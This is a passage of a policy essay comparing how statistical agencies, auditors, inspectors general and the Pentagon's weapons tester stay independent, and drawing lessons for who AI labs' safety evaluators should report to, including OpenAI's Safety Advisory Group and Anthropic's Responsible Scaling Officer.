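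McEntarfer had little opportunity to rig the estimates, because career staff compile them and the commissioner sees them only once they are complete, as her predecessor William Beach, a Trump appointee, pointed out. The revisions were unusually large, but late survey replies and updated seasonal adjustments cause revisions every month. The president did not need proof of misconduct to dismiss her, however. The law lets him end the commissioner's four-year term early, without the advance notice to Congress that he must give before removing an inspector general.

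McEntarfer's deputy, a career official, took over, and the monthly reports continued. Trump then nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, who had suggested suspending the monthly report and relying on quarterly data until the bureau fixed its methods. The White House withdrew the nomination that September. In the same month the bureau announced that its annual check against tax records would probably remove 911,000 jobs from the total for March 2025. The announcement is weak evidence that the bureau would publish unwelcome figures, because most of the overcount dated from the previous administration and the White House welcomed the correction as proof that the bureau was unreliable.

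The jobs report for November 2026, published on 4 December, is better evidence. Employers had cut 6,000 jobs when economists expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Revisions took another 78,000 jobs off the figures for September and October. The agency published these results sixteen months after a president dismissed its commissioner over weak hiring and downward revisions.

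This doesn't prove that the dismissal had no effect. A nervous statistician might put off improving a method if the change would lower the numbers, and nobody outside would notice. But a large distortion would be hard to hide, because many people work on each estimate, private companies publish rival figures, and the tax records arrive within the year. The routine did much more to protect the series than to protect the commissioner. The fixed release date mattered most here. The July figures were already public when Trump reacted to them, so he could punish the commissioner but could not hold the figures back.

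### The deficit that went without a vote

Andreas Georgiou took over ELSTAT, Greece's statistical authority, in August 2010, a few months after the country asked for a bailout. Greece had repeatedly understated its deficits, and its statistical office had until recently been part of the finance ministry. That November, Georgiou sent Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, corrected figures showing a 2009 deficit of more than 15% of national output, up from the 13.6% reported that spring. His opponents accused him of inflating the deficit and so pushing Greece deeper into austerity.

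Greek authorities opened a criminal investigation into Andreas Georgiou, president of Greece's statistical agency ELSTAT, in September 2011 and charged him in 2013 (Amstat News, 2023). He was accused of inflating official figures but never convicted of it, and European institutions accepted the figures. An appeals council cleared him for the third time in 2019, according to *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025).

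A separate case for breach of duty went worse for Georgiou. Prosecutors said that he had failed to convene ELSTAT's board, had held posts at the International Monetary Fund and in Greece at the same time, and had sent the deficit figures to Eurostat without a board vote. Three judges unanimously acquitted him in December 2016, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021), but he then faced a second trial on the same charges. Tsiliopoulos, in *UPD*, reported that the appeal court cleared him of the first two charges but convicted him of sending the figures without a board vote, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. Greece's supreme court upheld the conviction in 2018.

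Georgiou argued in his defence that the board had no right to vote on a statistic. The European Statistics Code of Practice makes the head of a statistical authority solely responsible for its methods and for the content and timing of its releases. In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial. The Greek supreme court agreed to reopen the case, a decision the International Statistical Institute welcomed (ISI, 2025), and annulled the conviction in the summer of 2026. A column in the newspaper Ta Nea, *Τέλος σε έναν δικαστικό εφιάλτη* (2026), is hostile to the Greek right but specific about the ruling. It reports the court's conclusion that the 2017 judges had misread the law and that Georgiou had followed the European code.

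The code supported Georgiou's position throughout, but it still took him 15 years to clear his name. As in the American case, the figures were better protected than the person who published them. A statistician watching this might conclude that the rules would eventually protect him, but that it could take most of the rest of his career.

The case also illustrates why a board should not vote on results. A board can sensibly set a budget, question a method or ask for an outside review. But voting on a deficit figure does not change the deficit, and it gives every member who dislikes the figure a chance to delay it or bargain over it. Greek prosecutors who could not show that the figure was wrong could also still have Georgiou punished for sending it without a vote.

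If one person has sole control, a government could appoint a loyalist who would publish flattering figures with no board to object. The European system guards against this through outside checks by Eurostat, which can question a country's figures and publish its reservations, as it did with Greece before 2010. This works better than a vote among people who may lack expertise and impartiality, because the checkers know how to find errors and have little reason to want a particular answer.

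An AI lab would make the equivalent mistake if it let a committee negotiate the evaluators' result. In the 52% case, executives have to decide whether to launch the model, and they may reasonably disagree with the evaluators about what the score means, but they have no reason to vote on whether it was 52%. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is more difficult because it falls between measuring the score and deciding whether to launch. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can make that decision, although it is partly a scientific judgement. The evaluators could write down their judgement first, and the committee could record its disagreement in a separate document without changing theirs.

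### What a lab can borrow

A fixed release calendar is the hardest of these protections for AI labs to copy. A monthly statistic has a natural date because months end on fixed days, but a lab's management sets a model's launch date and can move it. If the evaluators' report is due "before launch", its deadline moves too, and the report may never appear if the launch is cancelled. Software is also often delayed for innocent reasons, so outsiders would learn little from a delay. A lab can even decide that no report is due, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, whereas a statistical agency can't skip a month because it seems minor.

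A lab could partly solve this by tying the launch date to the report. If it could not release a model until ten working days after the evaluators filed their final report, managers could not shorten the time for reading it by moving the launch forward. They would then press the evaluators to file sooner, so the rule would also need a minimum testing period. Fixed dates for submitting results outside the lab would depend less on the launch, although the lab could still release a new model between two dates.

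Limits on early access need more adjustment for AI labs. A lab's executives need the test results before launch to decide whether to launch at all, whereas a minister has no say in whether the unemployment rate is published and so does not need to see it early. A lab can still copy the British rule about final form. The evaluators would finish their report before any executive with a stake in the launch could read it, and the executives and the safety committee would receive the same text at the same time. Engineers would still have to see some raw results to fix broken tests, so the lab should record who saw them early and what changed afterwards.

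Separating results from comment is easier and would require little of a lab. The evaluators would write the system card's account of the tests, including its summary, and management would explain the release decision in a separate section. Under a rule like Directive 4, the evaluators' summary of Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 would have given the original answers and the follow-up together, and management could have argued that the revised answers were the right ones. A lab could also publish the evaluators' section a day before the launch announcement, which would give outsiders much longer than the half hour that American statisticians get.

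Labs have a reason for secrecy that economic statisticians lack, since details of a biology test could help someone make a weapon. Statistical agencies withhold what each household or company told them but still publish the total. A lab could likewise withhold the dangerous questions and answers but publish the score, the margin of error and the evaluators' conclusion. If even the score would be hazardous, the lab could give the full result to someone outside the lab who is cleared to see it.

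Published methods will protect evaluators less than they protect statisticians. The jobs report has used broadly similar methods for decades, so a strange number stands out against hundreds of earlier ones. AI tests stop being useful as models improve, as Anthropic's automated research tests did with Opus 4.6. Whoever designs the replacement test has wide discretion, and its results can't be compared with a long series of earlier ones. Evaluators would therefore need to control which new tests are chosen as well as how they report the old ones.

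A dismissal can do more damage at a lab than at a statistical agency. Trump dismissed McEntarfer after the figures were public, and prosecutors pursued Georgiou over figures that Eurostat already had. A lab could remove an evaluator before anyone outside had seen the result, then give the report to a successor who knows what happened to the last person. The statistical codes offer little help here, because they protect decisions about data much more firmly than they protect the people who make those decisions.

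## How do auditors and inspectors stay independent of those they examine?

Auditors and inspectors often work for the organisations they examine, or take fees from them. A manager can lose a bonus or a career over a bad report, and the same manager may have a say in whether the examiner keeps the job. The rules on who may appoint, pay and remove auditors and inspectors are therefore more detailed than the equivalent rules in official statistics.

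### Two reporting lines for one auditor

Most large companies employ internal auditors, who check whether other departments follow the company's rules and control its risks. If the chief auditor answered only to the chief executive, an audit of the chief executive's favourite project would go to the chief executive and no one else. To prevent this, the profession's main rulebook, the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), has the chief auditor report "functionally" to the board and "administratively" to a senior manager, preferably the chief executive.

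The functional reporting line gives the board most of the power over the audit team. The board approves the team's work plan, its budget, and the charter that sets out its authority. It also authorises the appointment and removal of the chief auditor. Board members meet the chief auditor without managers present at least once a year, ideally every quarter. The administrative line covers matters such as expenses and personnel procedures, and gives the chief auditor enough standing to challenge other executives.

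The standards also cover disputes between the chief auditor and management over an audit's scope or findings. If a dispute could hinder the auditors' work, the chief auditor must give the board the facts so that it can decide whether to intervene. Once a year the chief auditor must tell the board whether the team is still independent and report any interference, such as withholding information, pressing auditors to change a finding, or cutting the budget so far that the team can't do its job. In the 52% case, evaluators with these rights could tell the board that management had refused them a week, without the permission of the manager who refused. But the board would not have to side with them or answer within 14 days.

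Reporting to the wrong executive on administrative matters can weaken an auditor's independence. The Institute of Internal Auditors gives the example of a chief auditor who reports to the chief financial officer and has to audit the treasury department, which the same officer runs. Judging their own work can also compromise auditors. If a chief auditor temporarily runs another function, the institute requires an independent outsider to cover audits of that function during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. An evaluator who had helped build a model's safeguards would have the same conflict when judging whether those safeguards work.

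The standards leave managers some influence. The board only provides "input" to senior management on the chief auditor's performance review and pay, so managers who can't dismiss a troublesome auditor can still hold down the auditor's pay. The board and the chief auditor may also agree to drop some of the protections if they record why and what will make up for the missing protections. If an organisation has no governing board, the word "board" can mean its head or its senior managers, and then the two reporting lines lead to the same people. The institute is a professional body and cannot fine a company that ignores its rules.

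Internal auditors mostly check other people's work, whereas a lab's evaluators produce the original measurements. The internal audit teams proposed for AI labs would therefore check the evaluators, not replace them. But the split reporting line could suit either team, since both need a manager for everyday matters and protection from that manager when they find something unwelcome.

### What American law added after WorldCom

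Cynthia Cooper ran internal audit at WorldCom, an American telephone company, and reported to its chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan. In June 2002 Sullivan asked her to postpone an audit of the company's capital spending. She continued, and took her suspicions to the chair of the board's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts. Her team had found that WorldCom was recording ordinary running costs as investments, which made its profits look larger. Within weeks the board dismissed Sullivan and the company disclosed a misstatement of $3.8 billion. Cooper's access to the audit committee helped expose the misstatement only because she was willing to defy her boss.

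Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month. The act bars stock exchanges from listing a company unless its audit committee meets certain conditions. Every member must be an independent director who takes no consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee must itself appoint, pay and oversee the outside audit firm, and settle disagreements between that firm and management. It can hire its own lawyers and advisers at the company's expense. It must also set up a way for employees to raise accounting concerns confidentially and anonymously.

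The committee needs the power to hire advisers, and its own money to pay them, because directors usually lack the knowledge or time to settle a disagreement between the auditor and the finance chief over a figure. Without that money, the committee would have to ask the finance chief to approve the cost of checking his own answer. A committee at an AI lab would likewise need to be able to pay a virologist to help it resolve a dispute over a biology test.

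Sarbanes-Oxley also bars company officers from coercing, manipulating or misleading the outside auditor in order to distort the accounts. An audit firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm in the previous year, which makes it harder to reward a lenient auditor with a senior job. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms' work.

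Congress still left companies paying the firms that audit them. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, urged Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, but Congress declined. The act also gives the audit committee much less explicit power over internal auditors than over the outside firm. Internal auditors' independence depends more on stock exchange rules, professional standards and the habits of their board.

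### Auditors who feared the audit committee

Sending an auditor's reports to the board can make the auditor more cautious, even though it looks like an obvious improvement. *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) describes an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors, along with a survey. The study compared auditors who reported to management with auditors who reported to an audit committee, at different levels of fraud risk. Auditors felt more personally threatened by reporting a high risk to the committee than to management, and they assessed the risk as lower when the committee would receive the report.

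An auditor has reasons to take a problem to a manager rather than to the committee. The manager can then fix it quietly. Reporting it to the committee means accusing the manager in front of people who can dismiss him, and the auditor then has to keep working near him. The committee may also ask why the auditor did not find the problem sooner. Directors who meet a few times a year can do little to protect an auditor from slights between meetings.

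The experiment measured judgements about a case, so it doesn't show how often auditors soften their reports at work. Nor does it show which group was closer to the truth, since auditors might exaggerate risks to get managers' attention when reporting to them. But it does count against giving evaluators a direct reporting line to the board and leaving the rest of their job unchanged. An evaluator might tell her manager that a model has probably crossed a threshold but write to the board that it is "close", so the board would get a weaker version of the finding despite hearing it directly from her.

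The threat should be smaller if the evaluator never has to choose whether to go to the board. If every finding went to the board in the same form, good or bad, sending an alarming one would not look like a personal attack on a manager. Norman and colleagues did not test this. Statisticians already benefit from something similar, since nobody at a statistical agency has to volunteer to publish a bad jobs report.

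### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors. Since 1996 the state has required many heavily polluting factories to choose and pay a private firm to audit them each year. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution in the air and wastewater, and send a report to the factory and the state regulator.

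Gujarat already had rules against collusion between factories and their auditors. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their licences. These rules had little effect. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements they reported.

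Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. They randomly chose about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory could not refuse.
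- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

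Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked some factories audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. About 56% of the repeat readings met the legal limits, compared with about 85% of the auditors' readings. So roughly 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory meeting the limits. The misreporting was especially clear for airborne particles, where 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

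The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at factories they had been assigned than at factories that had hired them. The difference therefore came from the arrangement rather than from more honest people joining the new system.

Factories under the new system also polluted less. In a separate survey about six months after the last audits, their emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower, and the dirtiest factories had improved the most. Duflo and colleagues think that these factories expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them. The regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment, so they had reason to expect this. Where nobody punishes violations, honest audits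 might make the records accurate without reducing pollution.

The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings. Repeat readings would deter an auditor less if leniency still won new customers. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the cost of the work would still be tempted to skip it. A lab that adopted only one part might get much less than a quarter of the benefit.

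Outside auditors of AI labs face similar pressure, because the lab usually chooses the auditor and agrees the terms. A respected assessor with a reputation to protect may resist this pressure better than a small firm in Gujarat did. But the Gujarat auditors also had something to lose, their licences, and they still wrote what their customers wanted.

A lab could easily copy the practice of repeating a sample of tests, but it would need a larger sample. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified ten readings, each with a 20% chance of a recheck, had an 89% chance of having at least one rechecked (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A lab that made four major launches a year and rechecked each with the same 20% probability would have a 41% chance of checking none of them. It would do better to recheck some tests at every launch, always including those closest to a threshold, where a small change in the result matters most.

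A recheck is also harder to interpret for an AI model than for a chimney. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants with the same equipment as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings suggested that the auditor was at fault. But two honest teams can get different scores from the same AI model because one is better at eliciting its capabilities. A recheck with the original settings would test whether the evaluators reported what they saw, and a second recheck using any methods the new team chose would test whether they had searched thoroughly enough.

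### Inspectors who report to Congress as well

American inspectors general look for fraud, waste and abuse inside federal agencies, so they examine their own superiors. The Inspector General Act of 1978 requires each inspector to keep both the head of the agency and Congress informed of serious problems, and to write a report for Congress twice a year. The president appoints the inspectors of the largest agencies, with the Senate's consent.

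For emergencies, the act provides what officials call the seven-day letter. An inspector who finds "particularly serious or flagrant" problems must report them immediately to the agency head, who has seven days to pass the report to Congress, according to the text of the act published by OpenJurist. The head may attach comments but may not withhold the report. This is close to what an evaluator would want in the 52% case, since management could still argue its side but could not stop the finding from reaching people outside the lab.

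Inspectors have hardly ever used the seven-day letter. Federal News Network, citing the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that no inspector sent one between 1990 and mid-1998. Only one inspector did in the three years from fiscal 2008. The transportation department's inspector sent none between January 2009 and August 2012, according to DOT OIG's *Letter to Chairman Issa Regarding Use of the Seven-Day Letter* (2012).

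The letter may still have had some effect. Darrell Issa, the congressman who asked inspectors about it, wrote that they often used the possibility of a letter to make agency leaders act. An inspector who gets a problem fixed this way has done useful work that the statistics don't record. But Issa complained that Congress then never learns of the problem. Inspectors also have to keep working with their agencies after sending a letter, and the auditors in Norman and colleagues' experiment became more cautious in a similar position. A lab that created an emergency channel for its evaluators should expect it to go unused for long periods, and would struggle to tell whether that was a good sign.

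### Seventeen dismissals and a lawsuit

A president may remove an inspector general but must tell Congress 30 days in advance. During his first term, President Trump removed inspectors general with little explanation beyond a loss of confidence. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons", according to Law & Crime.

On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general (Associated Press, *Federal judge refuses to reinstate 8 former inspectors general fired by Trump*, 2025). They learned of it from a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". Congress had received no notice. Eight of the inspectors sued in February, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Storch v. Hegseth*, says that after the dismissals the agencies cut off the inspectors' access to their devices, networks and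 buildings.

On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that the president had broken the law, but refused to give the inspectors their jobs back. Courts order reinstatement only to prevent "irreparable harm", and in her view losing 30 days in a job did not qualify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). If she had reinstated them, the president could have sent the proper notice and lawfully removed them 30 days later.

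Her reasoning shows a weakness in any rule that only delays a dismissal. The act entitled inspectors to 30 days' notice and an explanation, so that was the most they could lose when the president ignored it. The notice period was meant to give Congress time to object. After the dismissals, Congress could still have held hearings, refused to confirm replacements or withheld money from something the president wanted. Instead, the Senate moved ahead with some of the president's nominees for the vacant posts while the lawsuit was under way.

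Judge Reyes paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court had ruled on a related one, about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*, 2026). Inspectors general never had protection from dismissal without cause, and Congress would now probably struggle to give it to them. In July 2026, almost 18 months after the dismissals, Reyes was still setting dates for the next round of arguments.

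In February 2025 Paul Martin, the inspector general of the foreign aid agency USAID, warned that a funding freeze and staff cuts had damaged the controls that keep aid money from being misused. Trump fired him a day later, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. The warning was already public, as were the jobs figures that led to Erika McEntarfer's dismissal.

It has proved easier to take staff and money from inspectors general than to remove their duty to report. The Partnership for Public Service's *Weakening the watchdogs* found that the average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department lost 10% of its staff in the administration's first year. The same organisation's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found that these offices are completing fewer audits and investigations. The White House budget office also withheld fiscal 2026 funding from the inspectors' joint council, which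 trains their staff, runs many of their websites and hotlines, and investigates complaints against them. Collins and Grassley, two Republican senators who had promoted the law that created the council, wrote to ask the budget office to reverse the decision. Many offices also had no confirmed leader, according to *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*, a report by the watchdog group CREW.

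Inspectors could still report directly to Congress, however, and some continued to do so. In March 2026 the homeland security inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote to congressional committees about obstruction by his department. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* quotes an inspector's complaint that an agency's "intransigence" was impeding a criminal investigation with national security implications. Trump had appointed Cuffari in his first term and spared him in January 2025, so Cuffari may have felt safer than most inspectors.

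### The Pentagon's weapons tester

The job of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation at the US Defense Department is closer to an AI evaluator's than any auditor's is. In operational testing, ordinary troops use a new weapon in realistic conditions to see whether it works before the department buys it in quantity. The armed services and manufacturers that have spent years on a weapon want it to pass. Congress created the office in 1983 because it doubted that the services would test their own projects rigorously enough.

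The director reports to the defense secretary without going through the officials who buy weapons. The law also requires the director to send an annual report to the secretary and Congress at the same time. The secretary may comment on the report but has no right to approve it first. A president who removes the director must give Congress the reasons.

Two steps in buying a major weapon also depend on the director. Operational testing cannot start until the director has approved in writing the test plan and the adequacy of its funding. The department cannot move from limited to full production until the director has reported to the secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective. The director cannot forbid the purchase, so the secretary may still buy a weapon that performed badly, but Congress will have the same report.

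The F-35 fighter shows how well this rule holds and how buyers can work around it. The Pentagon had planned to approve full production in 2019 but could not do so until March 2024, because the final tests depended on a simulator that was years late. Neither the manufacturer nor the services could escape the requirement by waiting for the tester to give in. But "limited" production continued throughout, and the manufacturer had delivered more than 900 aircraft by the time of the decision. An AI lab could do the same by calling a release to millions of users a preview. A rule of this kind needs to limit what may happen before the report arrives, for example by capping the number of users.

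In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its earlier size, and to stop using contractors. He said a review had found duplicated work that the law did not require, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may well have been duplicated, since the services run their own tests. But the director's reports are useful because someone outside those services has examined the tests closely, and a smaller staff can do this for fewer tests.

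Hegseth made the cut without changing the director's legal powers. The office must still approve test plans and write its reports, and full production must still wait for those reports. But an overstretched office can meet these duties by reading the services' own results and adding less work of its own. The cut could also delay more weapons, which would give the services a better argument for abolishing the requirement to wait.

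### Rules that take effect by themselves

These arrangements differ in who controls the examiner's job and money, and in who hears the result.

| Examiner | Who can remove the examiner | Who controls the money | Who receives a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief internal auditor | The board | The board approves the budget; management sets pay | The board and senior management |
| Outside auditor of a listed US company | The audit committee | The audit committee, with company funds | The audit committee, then investors |
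| Assigned auditor in Gujarat | The regulator | A central fund | The factory and the regulator |
| Inspector general | The president, with 30 days' notice | Congress and the White House | The agency head and Congress |
| Pentagon test director | The president, with reasons to Congress | Congress and the defense secretary | The defense secretary and Congress |

The factories in Gujarat could not remove the auditor or change the fee, which helps explain the strong results there. In the two government cases, the president had authority over both the examiner and the agency being examined. He could not easily stop a report from reaching Congress, but he could replace its author, and his administration could cut the staff who would write later reports.

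The rules also differ in what happens when someone ignores them. Full production of a weapon cannot lawfully begin until the Pentagon's test director has reported, so the people who want the weapon have to make sure the report gets written. But if the president dismisses an inspector without notifying Congress, as has happened, the dismissal still takes effect at once, and the inspector has to challenge it in court and wait.

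Most of the other protections fall in between, because a person has to choose to use them. An inspector must decide to send a seven-day letter, and a director must decide to back an auditor against the chief executive. Cooper used her line to the board, and the board acted, but a less stubborn auditor or a board more loyal to management would have left WorldCom's accounts uncorrected. The repeat visits in Gujarat needed less courage from anyone, because their rate was fixed in advance and a formula set auditors' pay based on the results.

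A removal rule could work more like the production rule if a dismissal had no effect until the required notice had arrived. The inspector would keep the office, the network account and the right to report for those 30 days. An agency that cut off access early would be breaking a specific rule that a court could enforce the same day. An AI lab has the same complete control over its evaluators' laptops and passes as the agencies had over the inspectors'. Evaluators who lost both on the day of their dismissal could not finish a report, so a promise of notice would help them little unless it covered access as well as salary.

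## To whom should a lab's evaluators report?

An evaluator's manager sets the evaluator's pay and priorities, usually hears about a bad result first, and decides how hard to press it with executives. At an AI lab, that manager could be someone who builds models, a head of safety in the research division, or a risk executive outside research and product. The evaluators could also report functionally to the board, as chief auditors do. Evaluators further from the model-building teams are freer to deliver bad news but have a harder time finding out what those teams are doing.

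### Four positions for an evaluation team

Evaluators inside the model-building teams know the model best. They hear about a change in training on the day it happens, and they work beside the engineer who can repair a broken test. This matters because labs change models late. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies, Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it. The summary in the model card didn't mention them. An evaluator on the team could have known about the changes and judged whether they really were minor. But that evaluator's manager would also be responsible for the launch date. In the 52% case, the evaluators would have to ask for their extra week from the person with the most to lose by granting it, and nobody else would have to be told about the request.

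A head of safety within research can take such a request further. The evaluators still share a division with the model builders, so they keep much of their access to models and colleagues, and their boss is judged at least partly on safety. But safety teams compete with the model builders for computing time, and the executive who divides it up usually wants the next model finished. OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future models, but the team never got it, according to a Fortune report cited in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. A head of safety may also be in charge of building the safeguards that the evaluators judge, and so may not want to hear that those safeguards are inadequate.

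Evaluators could report to a risk executive separate from research and product. Banks have long had a chief risk officer, who can argue against a deal without having a sales target to meet. A lab's evaluators could likewise report their results to someone who gains nothing from the launch. But they would learn of a new model snapshot only when someone remembered to tell them, and they would have to borrow engineers from a division with its own deadlines. Good researchers might also avoid the team because they would rather work close to the models. The risk executive would also normally still answer to the chief executive.

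Functional reporting to the board gives evaluators the most protection from the chief executive. But the board is the furthest from the work, and few directors could tell a well-run virology test from a poor one. Evaluators might also soften what they write for the board, as the internal auditors did in Norman and colleagues' experiment. They would still need an executive to get them into the meetings of the teams that build the models.

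### What five labs have put in writing

Labs seldom publish their organisation charts, but their safety frameworks give some idea of who receives a finding and who acts on it. The relevant documents are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Frontier Governance Framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and xAI's Risk Management Framework. The entries for Meta and xAI are based on the Future of Life Institute's summaries.

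| Lab and latest document | Who weighs the findings | Who decides on release | The board's part | Audit of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (April 2025 and May 2026) | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | A committee reviews; the board can reverse | Security controls only |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Staff experts, then the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Hears afterwards, with one exception | An outside review of procedure about once a year |
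| Google DeepMind (April 2026) | Not named | An unnamed "governance function" | Not named | None described |
| Meta (April 2026) | Director of Alignment and Risk, with other reviewers | The Chief AI Officer | General oversight | None described, though an internal governance function reviews practice |
| xAI (August 2025, the version in the Index) | "Owners" of individual risks | Not defined | Not mentioned | None described |

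None of the five labs gives its evaluators a functional reporting line to the board in these documents. Meta comes closest to keeping evaluators inside the model-building teams. Its Director of Alignment and Risk runs the risk assessments and reports to the Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, who also leads model development. Wang has to give the director enough staff and computing time, which is a useful commitment, but he would also have to enforce it himself.

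xAI's framework allows the expected benefits of a release to outweigh a risk that a benchmark has identified. That can be reasonable, since no benchmark is perfect, but the framework doesn't say who does the weighing. An xAI evaluator with a worrying score therefore has no designated person to take it to, beyond the owner of that risk.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms and may reappoint them. It also picks the chair, a post meant to rotate. The framework doesn't name the members. In April 2025 a spokesperson told Obsolete that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had led the group for two months and was "functionally heading up all of the governance work".

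Although the group is called advisory, it makes some decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model might cause severe harm and determine what the evaluators test for. It also decides whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear. Because its members come from different parts of the company, they may spot a problem that a single team would miss.

But the membership rules do not exclude people whose own teams are waiting for the launch. Under OpenAI's framework, the chair makes any final decision the group has to make. If the group is divided over a dangerous model, one person chosen by the chief executive could therefore decide the group's view.

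If leadership rejects a recommendation, the public may never find out. The framework commits OpenAI to publishing its reasons for a major deployment, but not to disclosing that the group advised against it. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, excluding highly sensitive material, so they could discover that a launch went ahead against advice. This check depends on an employee thinking to ask.

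### Should OpenAI's leadership lose its override?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, recommended in July 2026 that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the group. The institute's panel of seven outside experts reviewed evidence up to 3 June. Reviewers set their own weights and the institute averaged their grades, so the recommendation reflects expert opinion about good governance rather than a known case in which OpenAI's leadership overruled the group.

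If leadership can reject any recommendation, the group can delay a launch only when the chief executive lets it. Removing that override would require the people who want the launch to satisfy the group, much as the Pentagon has to wait for its test director's report before full production.

Making the group's advice binding might achieve little on its own. The chief executive would take more care over whom to appoint. Members might also hesitate to recommend a delay if nobody could correct them, whereas today they can advise caution with little risk. And the group will sometimes be wrong. If it relied on a badly configured test, it could hold back a harmless model, and no one above it would have the authority to object.

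OpenAI would do better to change the appointments first, with longer terms and members whom the chief executive cannot choose alone. It could then keep the override but make it harder to use, by requiring the chief executive to sign a written explanation and send it, with the group's original recommendation, to the board and the evaluators. An executive with a good reason for the override could write the explanation in an hour, so the requirement would cause little delay in those cases.

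### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic makes one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for making its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, work. The post dates from the first version of the policy, in 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance think tank GovAI. The officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions to develop or deploy models, checks major contracts against it, and monitors whether the work has enough resources. Staff can also report suspected breaches to the officer.

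Under the version in force since 8 July 2026, staff experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models and collect criticism of it from colleagues. Both go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They then send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees. Sending the criticism with the report protects evaluators' findings from being shortened before they reach the executives, the board or the trustees. At least 200 employees also receive the final report unredacted, so an executive who played down a risk would be doing so in front of many people who knew the details.

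The board and the trust normally learn of the decision only afterward. They must approve the report themselves if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models. Anthropic evidently sees that this argument is tempting, since almost any lab could use it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer resembles a risk executive but may not be separate from research. The company's policy does not bar the officer from having another job, and in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A senior scientist understands the evaluators' results and can get engineers to help them, which an outsider might not manage. But someone who helps direct the research has a stake in the models it produces. The policy also does not explain what happens if the chief executive and the officer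 disagree. The officer has a veto if both have to approve, but is only an adviser if the chief executive prevails.

The policy addresses one obvious conflict of interest. Staff can report a breach to at least one executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member.

### Who can stop a launch at Google DeepMind?

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added a three-sentence governance section to its framework. According to the company, responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", with legal, compliance and safety reviews and procedures for escalating concerns. A model goes to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable.

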